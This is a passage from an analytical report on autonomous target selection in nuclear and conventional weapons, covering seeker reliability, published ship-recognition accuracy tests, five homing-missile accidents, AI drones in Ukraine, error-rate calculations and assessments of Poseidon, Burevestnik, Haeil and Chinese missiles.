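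The target's crew will also try to deceive the seeker. They can release clouds of metal strips that reflect radar, or noisemakers that distract a torpedo. A successful decoy saves the ship that released it, but the weapon may search again and find a ship that has no decoys. A warship could also switch off its military radar and turn on an ordinary navigation radar, so that a filter based on signals would reject it. These tricks give the attacker a reason to loosen the filters, which would let more merchant ships through as targets.

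Hruby and Miller describe how changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Fooling a moving seeker at sea this way would be much harder than altering a picture file. An opponent could also tamper with the training data, and the designers might not notice until the weapon made a mistake.

A weapon can also recognize a target correctly and still hit something it shouldn't. SIPRI notes that existing systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target. A destroyer moored in a neutral port may match the stored signature as well as one at sea. The weapon would avoid the moored ship only if someone had excluded the port beforehand and the weapon had estimated its own position correctly.

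### Tests outside the training conditions

Governments often keep secret the data used to train and test military recognition software, but published tests on civilian ships and vehicles show how far accuracy can fall when conditions change.

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested six image-recognition models on two collections of satellite radar images. FUSARShip shows details down to about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip down to about 20 metres. The researchers left the main part of each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it to sort ships into cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for the three types. Guessing would score 33.3%.

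The best model scored 73.4% when trained and tested on FUSARShip. When it was tested on OpenSARShip instead, it scored 36.8%, only slightly better than guessing. Training and testing on OpenSARShip produced 53.2%, which fell to 32.0% when the test used FUSARShip.

Another model, Prithvi, scored higher after the switch to FUSARShip, labelling 64.5% of all ships correctly, but only because it called nearly every ship a cargo ship and about 64% of the images showed cargo ships. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships, none of the tankers and almost none of the fishing boats. If a navy tested a seeker mostly on warships, the seeker could get a similar score by labelling everything a warship.

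Awais and colleagues also removed one ship type from training and checked whether the models were less confident when shown it. They measured how often a ship of the unfamiliar type received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. With the network's ordinary confidence score, the best result in each of six trials ranged from 42% to 75%, and three were below 50%. In those three, the models tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar ships. A confidence threshold would not have reliably screened them out. Another method, which measured how far a new image lay from the average of each known class, reached 88% in one trial but 48% in another.

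The jump in resolution makes this a severe test, and a navy would presumably train a seeker on images from the same kind of sensor. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed one condition at a time. They used a drone to take 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and compared ten methods of classifying the vehicles. The table gives the percentage of vehicles identified correctly by SARATR-X, the most accurate model in matched conditions, and by the best method in each test.

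| Difference between training and test | SARATR-X | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Simple scenes, then city, factory and woodland | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| Low viewing angle, then steeper ones | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Vehicles seen from some directions, then from others | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| One radar frequency band, then another | 89.2 | 89.2 |

In woodland, SARATR-X identified only 2.7% of the vehicles, about what guessing among 40 types would achieve. The test with new scenes used fewer training images than the matched test, but that can't explain most of the drop, because the frequency test had a training set of similar size. The methods that did best on new scenes were not the best on new angles.

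These percentages are not error rates for weapons. Telling 40 vehicles apart is harder than telling a warship from a fishing boat, and confusing two models of van would hardly matter. Neither study tested a large general-purpose AI model, which might do better in unfamiliar scenes. But nobody in these tests was trying to fool the software. The results do show that high accuracy in familiar conditions is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. Liu and colleagues point out that many methods reach nearly 99% accuracy on the standard vehicle collection from the 1990s, whose published images come mostly from one grassy location. A network trained on those images can learn to associate a vehicle with its background, which doesn't help identify the vehicle in other places.

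Other sensors have similar problems. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports that infrared detection often becomes much less accurate when conditions change, although its new method outperformed earlier ones on three datasets. Underwater sound and background noise vary strongly from place to place. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), which studies communication signals, not torpedoes, adds that researchers usually lack sea-trial data from the setting where a system will operate.

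### What changes with a nuclear warhead

The seeker works the same way with a nuclear warhead, but it is harder to test under realistic conditions. Armies that use attack drones every day can record the failures and retrain the software, but no state can do this with nuclear strikes. Designers can test the seeker with a dummy warhead against old ships or in exercises, but not against the enemy's real fleet, which may behave very differently in a nuclear war.

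Hruby and Miller expect developers to fill some of the gaps in nuclear data with simulations. A simulation contains only the conditions its makers thought to include. Even for ordinary vehicles, simulated radar images differ from measured ones in background, reflections and noise, according to Liu and colleagues. Nuclear weapons also tend to stay in service for decades, so the seeker may encounter types of ship that did not exist when engineers built its library.

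Earlier nuclear explosions could change what a weapon's sensors detect. Explosions at high altitude disturb radar and radio by ionising the air. Fires could overwhelm an infrared seeker, and an underwater explosion fills the sea with noise and bubbles. A damaged carrier that was burning, leaning to one side and no longer using its radar might match the stored carrier signature less well than an undamaged tanker nearby. Navigation by scene matching could also become less reliable, because a burnt city would no longer look like the stored picture, although terrain matching could still use the city's hills.

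The last known underwater nuclear test was in 1962 and the last atmospheric test was in 1980, so designers have almost no recordings from modern seekers of the conditions a nuclear explosion creates. A retaliatory weapon would probably face those conditions, though the first weapon fired in a war would not.

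## How often do such weapons hit the wrong thing?

Nobody knows how often weapons that select their own targets hit the wrong thing. No state has used a nuclear weapon in this way, so the evidence comes from conventional missiles and drones. Mistakes by these weapons tend to become public when somebody dies, and armed forces rarely publish how many other shots went as planned. Still, five well-known accidents give a fair idea of how a seeker comes to follow the wrong object.

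### Five accidents with homing missiles

All five missiles carried conventional or dummy warheads, although the Soviet Union also built a nuclear version of the S-200, the air-defence missile in the 2001 accident.

| Year | Who launched | Intended target | What the missile hit | Deaths | Victim's country | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Argentina (Exocet) | British carrier group | Merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor | 12 | United Kingdom | Seeker, perhaps misled by decoys |
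| 1988 | United States (Harpoon) | Old hulk | Freighter Jagvivek | 1 | India | Both: launch near a freighter, seeker followed it |
| 2001 | Ukraine (S-200) | Target drone | Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 | 78 | Russia; Russian and Israeli victims | Both, though Ukraine later disputed it |
| 2016 | Taiwan (Hsiung Feng III) | None, only a simulated target | Fishing boat Hsiang Li Sheng | 1 | Taiwan | Both: crew launched by mistake, seeker found the boat |
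| 2020 | Iran (Noor) | Practice target | Support ship Konarak | 19 | Iran | Probably both: ship too close, seeker followed it |

The Jagvivek accident comes closest to the danger that Horowitz and colleagues described in 2019, because people deliberately fired the missile and it hit a third country's ship. A US Navy jet launched an unarmed Harpoon missile at a hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. According to the Navy, the jet fired so close to the path of the Jagvivek, a freighter, that the missile's seeker homed on it instead of the hulk (Deseret News, 1988).

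The Navy and the freighter's captain disagreed about why the ship was there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy said the Jagvivek had entered restricted waters and that the Navy had given notice of the exercise four days earlier. The captain said he had followed a course the Navy gave him, and that 40 minutes before the impact the missile range had told him he was clear of the area. The pilot fired from too far away to see either ship.

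The shot failed because of one unexpected ship, even though conditions were easy for a homing missile. The Navy had tried to clear several thousand square miles of sea, and the target was a hulk. At the newspaper's figure of 684 miles an hour, a Harpoon covers its nominal range of 65 miles in under six minutes. A freighter moving at an assumed 15 knots would travel about 1.4 nautical miles in that time.

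The Iranian accident followed a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. The Konarak had put out a practice target in the Gulf of Oman and was still nearby when the frigate Jamaran fired. DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020) reports that state television blamed the ship for "not creating enough distance between itself and the target". Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) says the missile locked on to the Konarak instead of the target, which is plausible because a 47-metre ship may well return a stronger echo than a practice target. But the Iranian navy's own statements gave no details of the cause, according to Janes' *Iranian support ship crippled in missile test*. The US military said the accident happened close to a busy international shipping lane, according to USIP's *Iranian Warship Struck by Friendly Fire* (2020), so other countries'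 ships were not far away.

In the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a British carrier group that included HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible, and the ships released chaff (radar-reflecting metal strips) to deceive the missiles' seekers. The missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area, according to a British minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W*, 1983).

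Many accounts say that decoys diverted the missiles from Hermes to the merchant ship. A British admiral had reportedly told journalists much the same, so a member of Parliament asked the minister about it. The minister confirmed that the ships had fired chaff, but he did not say that the chaff had diverted the missiles or that the Argentine pilots had aimed at Hermes in particular. *Atlantic Conveyor*, an amateur history site, adds another possible cause. The ship was supposed to point its stern at incoming missiles to minimize its radar echo, but it turned the wrong way.

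The defence protected both carriers, but the missiles kept searching and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, which was harder to conceal. It was a British ship carrying helicopters and stores for the war, so the mistake did not bring another country into the conflict. A neutral tanker at the edge of the same search area might also have been hit.

The missile in the Flight 1812 accident also lost its target. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001* gives the usual account, in which an S-200 missed a drone during a Ukrainian exercise in Crimea, homed in on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it. StrategyPage (2001) gives a slightly different account, in which another missile had already destroyed the drone and the S-200, left without a target, switched to the airliner. The manufacturer reportedly said such retargeting was possible but not supposed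 to happen.

The S-200's semi-active seeker depends on a radar beam from the ground. If the missile homed on the airliner, the airliner must have been in a beam the crew was pointing. The organisers also held the exercise within reach of an air route over the Black Sea. Both the people and the missile therefore contributed.

Within days of the crash, the head of Ukraine's Security Council conceded that an S-200 could have hit the plane by accident, ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* reported. The government later paid $15.6 million to the victims' relatives, according to the Kyiv Post. But when the airline sued, a lawyer for Ukraine told The Moscow Times that "it couldn't have been that missile" and listed discrepancies of up to a minute in the investigators' timings. The court rejected the airline's claim without considering what had caused the crash. The investigators were acting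 on Russia's behalf, so their conclusion calls for some caution, but Ukraine's early admission supports it.

Nobody had ordered a launch in the Taiwanese accident. A petty officer was rehearsing the procedure alone aboard a corvette docked in Kaohsiung. The defence ministry's investigation found that the crew had fitted launch connectors to four missiles when only two had safety devices (Chen, *MND explains cause of missile incident*). The control system was in combat mode, and the petty officer pressed the button. A ministry source told Defense News (2016) that he had given the missile a simulated target about 40 nautical miles away.

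The missile flew for about two minutes and then "automatically searched for a target", according to a Liberty Times Net report on the court's verdict. It went through the fishing boat without exploding, killing the captain and injuring his son and two crew members, one Vietnamese and one Filipino (Taipei Times, 2016). The court jailed three members of the corvette's crew for negligence.

The crew caused the accidental launch, but the fatal hit occurred because the missile's seeker selected the boat. With inertial guidance alone, the missile would probably have come down in empty sea near its false coordinates. Officials had promoted the Hsiung Feng III as an "aircraft carrier killer", yet it hit a small carbon-fibre boat that reflected little radar. The ministry source praised the missile as "very efficient". The boat met any minimum target size the designers had set. The navy promised to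 redesign the system to prevent accidental launches, but that would not change which targets the seeker can select after launch.

In each of the four accidents at sea, the missile seems to have found an object that met its criteria and followed it, so better maintenance would not have helped. Nothing in the public accounts points to a broken seeker. In two of the five accidents the victims came from third countries, although both happened in peacetime exercises whose organisers wanted no bystanders in the area.

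### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced newer evidence, but most of it concerns drones whose targets people still choose. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Underdog, a module that flies a drone through the last stage of an attack after the pilot puts a cursor on the target. Underdog is degree 2 because a person picks the target. Its maker had supplied more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that Ukraine's AI systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

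Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The technicians work with these weapons every day, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they gave no figures. The newspaper watched a demonstration that was much easier than combat, in which a drone repeatedly chased a single car across open fields in daylight, with no other traffic.

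The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed three civilians. Operators had sent the drone, a Molniya, towards a petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick the final target. Ukrainian specialists said that its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank. An analyst at CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

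Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was steering the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included this one sent no radio signals. Each carried a small computer, and the one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so investigators could examine its stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, but it comes mainly from one side in the war.

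The attack is weaker evidence about target recognition. The software may have correctly identified a propane tank and then failed to steer the drone to it. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be present regardless of what the software recognised. A drone with a human pilot could have killed the same three people.

Reports about the V2U, another Russian drone, are less clear. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that V2Us attacked groups of people, including at markets. The AI-written summary does not establish whether the drones made a recognition error by mistaking the civilians for soldiers, or whether they attacked any group of people they found or went where an operator had sent them.

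Ukraine has tried such weapons too. In 2024 it sent ten quadcopters to the front, programmed to attack whatever they found in a set area, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist*. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones had no video feed. Piloted drones later visited the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware, so it is unclear what most of the ten attacked, if anything.

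No public error rate exists for drones that select their own targets. To calculate one, investigators would need to know how many drones flew, what each one attacked and what its operators had wanted it to attack. A drone with no radio is hard to jam, but it also can't send back a record of its mistakes. Under Kokhanovskyy's test, if the order covers everything in an area, nothing there counts as a wrong target, so the error rate could be zero even if the drones killed a farmer.

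### Why accidents do not give an error rate

An error rate is the number of wrong hits divided by the number of shots. The five accidents are only some of the wrong hits, and they can't be used to work out the number of shots. To take two invented totals, five wrong hits in 500 comparable shots would be a rate of 1%, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%. Successful practice shots seldom make the news, and navies have little reason to publish a full list.

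The record also leaves out some wrong hits. A missile that locks on to the wrong ship but then runs out of fuel or falls into the sea may leave no trace of its error. A missile that attacks a cloud of chaff has also picked the wrong object, but the defenders will call that a success. In a large battle, the side that fired may never find out which ship each missile hit. Counting these errors would raise the estimated error rate and counting the missing successes would lower it, but the known accidents alone can't show which effect is larger.

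Even a complete record would reflect only the conditions in which people actually fired. Four of the five accidents happened in exercises or rehearsals, and two of those at sea involved practice areas that crews were supposed to keep clear. In a war, a commander cannot clear the sea around an enemy fleet. But commanders in peacetime may take shots close to their own ships that they would avoid with a nuclear warhead.

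Testing could supply a rate, but it takes many shots to rule out a rare error. Suppose the true chance of hitting the wrong ship is p on each shot. The chance of seeing no such error in n independent shots is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a navy fires 30 missiles and all of them go to the right ship, the error rate could still be 9.5%, because a navy with that rate would get a perfect record about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 shots without an error, or nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. Few navies could afford to fire that many large missiles. They can test the seeker's software far more often on recordings or simulated scenes, but the result then depends on whether the scenes resemble a real war.

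The closest thing to a published error rate comes from the 1980s simulation of the anti-ship Tomahawk, in which eight of 139 missiles (about 6%) hit neutral ships. The simulation covered only one type of missile in one setting, and the rate would have been different with more neutral ships in the area.

### How other ships change the odds

A simple calculation can separate the effect of the seeker's quality from the effect of the number of ships near the target. Suppose a weapon enters an area containing its target and 20 other ships. It encounters them one at a time in random order and attacks the first one it identifies as the target. When it encounters the real target, it has a 95% chance of recognizing it, and when it encounters any other ship, it has a 2% chance of mistaking that ship for the target. These numbers are invented, and a seeker this accurate would perform much better than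 most civilian ship-recognition software has in published tests.

To hit the target, the weapon must first reject every ship it meets on the way. If it meets k other ships before the target, the chance that it rejects them all is 0.98ᵏ, and it must then accept the target. Because the order is random, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 20, so each of the 21 cases has a probability of 1/21:

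P(target) = (0.95 ÷ 21) × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98²⁰)

The sum in the second bracket equals (1 − 0.98²¹) ÷ 0.02, or about 17.29. Multiplying by 0.95 and dividing by 21 gives 0.782, so the weapon hits its target about 78% of the time.

It attacks nothing only if it rejects the target and all 20 other ships:

P(nothing) = 0.05 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.033

The weapon hits one of the other ships about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.782 − 0.033 = 0.185), even though it would accept any given one of them only 2% of the time. The table applies the same method to other cases.

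| Case | Hits target | Hits another ship | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 other ships | 78.2% | 18.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 other ships | 40.9% | 58.4% | 0.7% |
| 100 other ships, each accepted with probability 0.002 | 86.1% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| 20 other ships, target gone | – | 33.2% | 66.8% |
| 100 other ships, target gone | – | 86.7% | 13.3% |

With 100 other ships nearby, the same seeker is more likely to hit one of them than its target. It also almost always finds a ship to attack, so it would score higher in the crowded sea on a test that didn't check whether the ship was the right one. Making the seeker ten times better at rejecting other ships lowers the chance of a wrong hit to about 10%, which is still high for a nuclear weapon.

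Doubling the time since the target was last sighted could increase the number of other ships the weapon encounters from 20 to 80. That would raise the chance of hitting one of them from 18% to 52%, even with the same seeker. A weapon that arrives after its target has left can only attack the wrong ship or nothing. The last two rows of the table resemble the Taiwanese accident, in which the missile searched for a target that had never existed.

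The results depend heavily on the assumption that the weapon meets ships in random order. Planners would normally send it to where they expect the target to be, so it might meet the target early. The chance of hitting one of 20 other ships would fall to 1.7% if the weapon always met the target first, and rise to 33% if it always met the target last, perhaps because it had to cross a shipping lane on the way. The calculation also simplifies by assuming that the weapon attacks the first acceptable ship. A seeker that looked at every ship and then picked the best match could do better, provided it had enough time and fuel and ranked the ships well. The calculation leaves out decoys and treats every ship as equally easy to reject, although a large tanker would be harder to reject than a fishing boat.

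The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unlikely. Heavy seas or an unfamiliar coast would affect the seeker's view of every ship at once. Suppose the weapon never accepts a wrong ship on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth it accepts each one with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.02. With 20 other ships, the overall chance of a wrong hit drops from 18% to about 8%, but all of the wrong hits happen on the bad days, when the chance is about 78%. A state that fired several weapons on such a day could expect most of them to hit the wrong ships.

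## Can any nuclear weapon today choose its own target?

Some Russian anti-ship missiles probably can, if Russia still keeps nuclear warheads for them. Their radar seekers pick out a ship near the end of the flight. There is no good public evidence that any other nuclear weapon can choose its own target, including Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Horowitz and colleagues discussed in 2019.

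Most nuclear weapons are ballistic missiles, bombs and land-attack cruise missiles that go to coordinates people have entered, so they work at degree 1 or 2. The table covers the weapons that analysts most often call autonomous, and some that are closely related to a weapon that has a seeker. The last column grades the evidence about how each weapon finds its target. This evidence is often much weaker than the evidence that the weapon exists.

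| Weapon | Status in late 2026 | Likely degree | Evidence for that degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon (Russia) | In testing | 1 or 2 against coasts, unclear against ships | Weak |
| Burevestnik (Russia) | In testing, or close to deployment | 2 | Weak |
| Haeil (North Korea) | Tested, deployment unclear | 1 or 2 | Weak |
| DF-26 (China) | In service | 1 or 2 with a nuclear warhead, up to 3 for the anti-ship version | Moderate |
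| DF-17 (China) | In service, nuclear role unconfirmed | 1 or 2 | Weak |
| CJ-10 (China) | In service, nuclear role disputed | 2 | Moderate |
| Anti-ship missiles (Russia) | In service | 3 | Strong for the seekers, moderate for the nuclear warheads |
| New nuclear cruise missiles (United States) | In development | 2 | Moderate |

### Poseidon: speeches, a test and a submarine

Putin presented Poseidon on March 1, 2018, as an uncrewed underwater vehicle that could cross oceans at great depth with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Its targets include "aircraft groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure" in the English version of the speech carried by PortNews. Interfax's *Russia designs 'fantastic' unmanned subs* has "aircraft carrier forces" instead of "aircraft groups", which is a more plausible target for a torpedo. The Russian defence ministry confirmed that July that carriers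 were a target, saying Poseidon would let the navy "fight carrier-led and surface action groups" and strike coastal facilities at intercontinental range, according to Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a brief from the Hertie School in Berlin.

Russia has therefore given the weapon two jobs that call for very different guidance.

TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* reports that Putin announced Poseidon's first test under nuclear power on October 29, 2025, and said it had taken place the day before. He said a submarine had launched Poseidon with a booster engine, and that Poseidon's reactor had then started and run for a time. He did not say where this happened or give other details, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully*. If his account is true, the test shows that the launch method and the reactor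 work, but not how Poseidon finds a target.

Poseidon does not appear to be in regular service yet, though Russian statements about its deployment have been inconsistent. Putin declared it ready for deployment in November 2025, but outsiders have verified little about its real status, according to Cole's *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (2026). In July 2026 Putin told sailors that the weapon was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). Russian experts interviewed by the newspaper Izvestia expected the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030. A Chinese article that relays the interviews, 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), adds that testing continues, probably from the submarine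 Belgorod.

The best physical evidence for the programme is the Khabarovsk, the first submarine that Russia designed specifically to carry Poseidon. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that work began in 2014 and the navy expected to receive the submarine in 2020, but the shipyard launched it on November 1, 2025, and it first put to sea on August 17, 2026. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will join the Pacific Fleet. The yard began a second submarine of the class, the Orenburg, in 2025. Russia presumably intends to deploy Poseidon, since it is building submarines for it, but nobody can tell from a submarine's hull what its torpedoes search for.

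Russia's defence ministry said the Khabarovsk submarine would use modern underwater weapons, "including robotic systems of various types", according to Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*. That description is vague, because "robotic" could mean anything from a torpedo on a fixed course to a vehicle that searches for its own targets.

Some critics doubt that Poseidon exists. An opinion article in Geopolitical Monitor argues that Russia has shown no launch, no working vehicle and no system for planning or controlling a mission. The lack of any public sign of a control system is a reasonable ground for doubt, although Russia would have good reason to hide one. The article also wrongly claims that underwater navigation is impossible without satellites. Submarines have crossed oceans submerged using inertial navigation since the 1950s. Nilsen reports that surface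 ships and the Belgorod have taken Poseidon into Arctic waters for testing, and Lemmer cites a US intelligence count of at least 11 tests by 2019. The weapon is probably real, even if Putin exaggerates its performance.

### Poseidon against a coast

Hruby and Miller concluded in 2021 that people probably set Poseidon's detonation point before launch. They reasoned that its warhead is so large that the weapon doesn't need to be precise. Most experts put the yield at about two megatons, according to Lemmer, though estimates run up to 100. Hruby and Miller judged the weapon semi-autonomous but said they could not verify this, and that it was unclear whether Poseidon could steer around obstacles.

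H. I. Sutton, an analyst who runs the submarine blog Covert Shores, reached a similar view from Poseidon's design. Horowitz and colleagues quote his prediction that the weapon's route planning would be "relatively direct" and also simple, which would make it reliable. Sutton was disputing a 2016 Russian article that suggested Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. Even if the article was right, evasion would affect only the weapon's route, not its target.

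Against coastal targets, Poseidon would by far most likely head for a preset point. A navigation error of a mile or two would make little difference with a two-megaton warhead aimed at a port. If Poseidon needed to correct its position, it could match the seabed against a stored map, which would make it degree 2 rather than degree 1.

Poseidon might also wait at sea before attacking. Lemmer asks whether it is just a large torpedo or a vehicle that could roam for months until someone orders it to strike, and describes rumours of a version that Russia could leave on the seabed. Dmitry Boltenkov, one of the experts in the Izvestia interviews, said that Poseidon could lie motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. A weapon that waits for an order can still have a fixed target, because its operators can enter the coordinates beforehand or send them with the order.

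Asia Times describes a scenario by the naval writer Thomas Siu in which Perimeter, Russia's semi-automated retaliation system, signals Poseidons already on patrol to attack American port cities. This would automate part of the decision to launch, but people would still have chosen the cities.

### Poseidon against aircraft carriers

A large warhead is much less help against a ship that is moving. Suppose Poseidon heads for the carrier's position at the moment of launch and explodes there. The carrier escapes if it can leave the lethal area before the torpedo arrives. The greatest distance from which the attack could be sure of success is therefore:

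launch distance = lethal radius × (torpedo speed ÷ ship speed)

SUBROC, the American nuclear depth bomb with a 200-kiloton warhead, had a lethal radius of about 2.5 miles against submarines. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so a two-megaton warhead, ten times as powerful, would reach about 5.4 miles. In the time a carrier at 30 knots travels that far, Poseidon at 70 knots would travel about 12.6 miles, which gives the launch distance. A submarine that close to a carrier could use an ordinary torpedo instead.

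The effects of even a 100-megaton warhead would reach only about 20 miles, which gives a launch distance of 46 miles. These figures are rough, because surface ships differ from submarines and an explosion's effects depend on its depth. But Russia describes Poseidon as an intercontinental weapon, and no plausible correction would raise the launch distance from 46 miles to several thousand.

Hruby and Miller applied their inference about a preset point to carrier groups as well as coasts. The inference holds for carriers in some circumstances. A carrier in its home port is a coastal target. Carriers also tend to stay in one area for days while launching aircraft, and they pass through narrow straits, where an attacker could place the weapon in advance. In open ocean, a preset point would work only if the carrier happened to be near it.

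Poseidon would otherwise need either updates on the way or a way to search for its target, as Lemmer also argues. Updates would keep people in charge of the target. If the last position report were less than about ten minutes old when the torpedo arrived, a two-megaton warhead could cover the remaining uncertainty about the target's position without a seeker. But updates would be hard to deliver, because only very low radio frequencies penetrate seawater, and they don't reach anywhere near Poseidon's reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres. The torpedo would have to come up or trail a long antenna, and either would make it easier to find and stop.

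Poseidon could instead find the carrier by listening for it, as ordinary torpedoes have done with their targets for decades. But at 70 knots, the noise of rushing water and machinery would drown out most other sounds, so the vehicle would probably have to slow down to hear. It would also have to find the right group of ships in an enormous area. The last stage would be easier because the warhead kills within five miles, so Poseidon would not need to tell the carrier from its escorts. A simple rule such as "go to the loudest cluster of ships" might be enough. That would be degree 3, or degree 4 if the vehicle roamed for days and could attack several kinds of target.

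Progress in civilian and military underwater drones offers limited guidance on whether Russia could build this. In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study from the French Institute of International Relations, Furgolle (2026) finds that fully autonomous underwater operations are still at a very early stage, with communications and endurance among the main limits. But a reactor would solve the endurance problem. The study also excludes torpedoes, and the long, adaptable missions it considers are much harder than a crude search.

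Lemmer reports that some analysts doubt the anti-carrier role. Apart from official statements and experts who repeat them, there is little sign that Russia has prepared for it. A coastal, second-strike role explains the weapon's range, depth and warhead without assuming any technology that outsiders haven't seen. Russian officials may also have mentioned carriers because doing so is easy and worries the US Navy. The coastal role is better supported, but if Russia does mean to hunt carriers across an ocean, the weapon needs either a communications link or the ability to select its own target.

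### Has the evidence changed since 2019?

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own targets. Later developments concern its engine, its submarines and its date of entry into service, and don't contradict this finding. In 2021 Hruby and Miller described its intended degree of autonomy as undisclosed, and in 2022 Lemmer still listed it as an open question. According to Asia Times, a 2025 article by July Decarpentrie in Space & Defense concludes that outsiders can't assess Poseidon's reported capabilities with any accuracy.

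Poseidon has therefore become a more credible weapon, but the evidence that it selects its own targets is no stronger. Classified Russian documents or an obscure technical publication might contain stronger evidence.

### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor. In 2018 Putin claimed it had a "practically unlimited range" and an "unpredictable flight path", as quoted in WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be intercepted*. A flight path can be unpredictable to the defender even if planners set every turn before launch.

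The missile has a poor record. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, cited by Cole, counted at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes, and an explosion during work on the weapon killed five people in 2019. A flight on October 21, 2025 seems to have been its first successful long-endurance test. According to the Arms Control Association, Putin said afterwards that the armed forces still had to decide how to use the missile and prepare the infrastructure for it. In 2024, satellite-image analyst Decker Eveleth found a possible launch site next to a nuclear warhead store at Vologda.

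Hruby and Miller note that Burevestnik might stay in the air for days and might loiter or change course, but they found no public detail about its autonomy. Loitering could give people more control if they launched the missile in a crisis and chose its target later by radio. It could also let the missile search for a mobile target, such as a truck-mounted launcher, but nobody has shown that Burevestnik has a sensor for that. A missile that flies low over land for thousands of miles needs to correct its position, so the best guess is degree 2.

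### Haeil

North Korea unveiled Haeil, which it calls an underwater nuclear attack drone, in March 2023. State media said it would target enemy naval groups and major ports, much like Poseidon, and would cause a "radioactive tsunami". South Korea's military said at the time that the North had probably exaggerated or invented some of its claims. It is unclear whether North Korea has since deployed the drone.

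If North Korea's own figures are accurate, Haeil is poorly suited to hunting moving ships. State media said in April 2023 that the Haeil-2 version had covered a simulated 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours and 6 minutes, an average of 14 kilometres an hour (about 7.6 knots), or roughly a quarter of a carrier's speed. State media also described test courses in ovals and figures of eight that ended in an explosion at a set place. This sounds like a vehicle following a programmed route to a preset point, which would put it at degree 1 or 2.

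A slow weapon could still attack a ship by waiting for it. North Korea could park a Haeil outside a harbour and have it explode when it detected the sound of a warship, as some naval mines do. The Haeil would then be working at degree 3. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built such a trigger, but the trigger would need much less technology than pursuing a ship across open sea.

### China's missiles

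The DF-26 is a Chinese ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It is dual-capable, meaning it can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the Pentagon says crews can swap the two quickly. China also has an anti-ship version, which needs late updates or a seeker, so it may well work at degree 3.

It doesn't follow that China has a nuclear missile with a seeker. A ballistic missile's seeker would normally sit with the warhead in the front section, which separates from the rocket. A crew that fitted a nuclear front section could therefore be removing the seeker along with the conventional explosive. Outside analysts generally treat the anti-ship role as conventional and the nuclear role as land attack. This fits what is publicly known, but China has not published the details that would confirm it.

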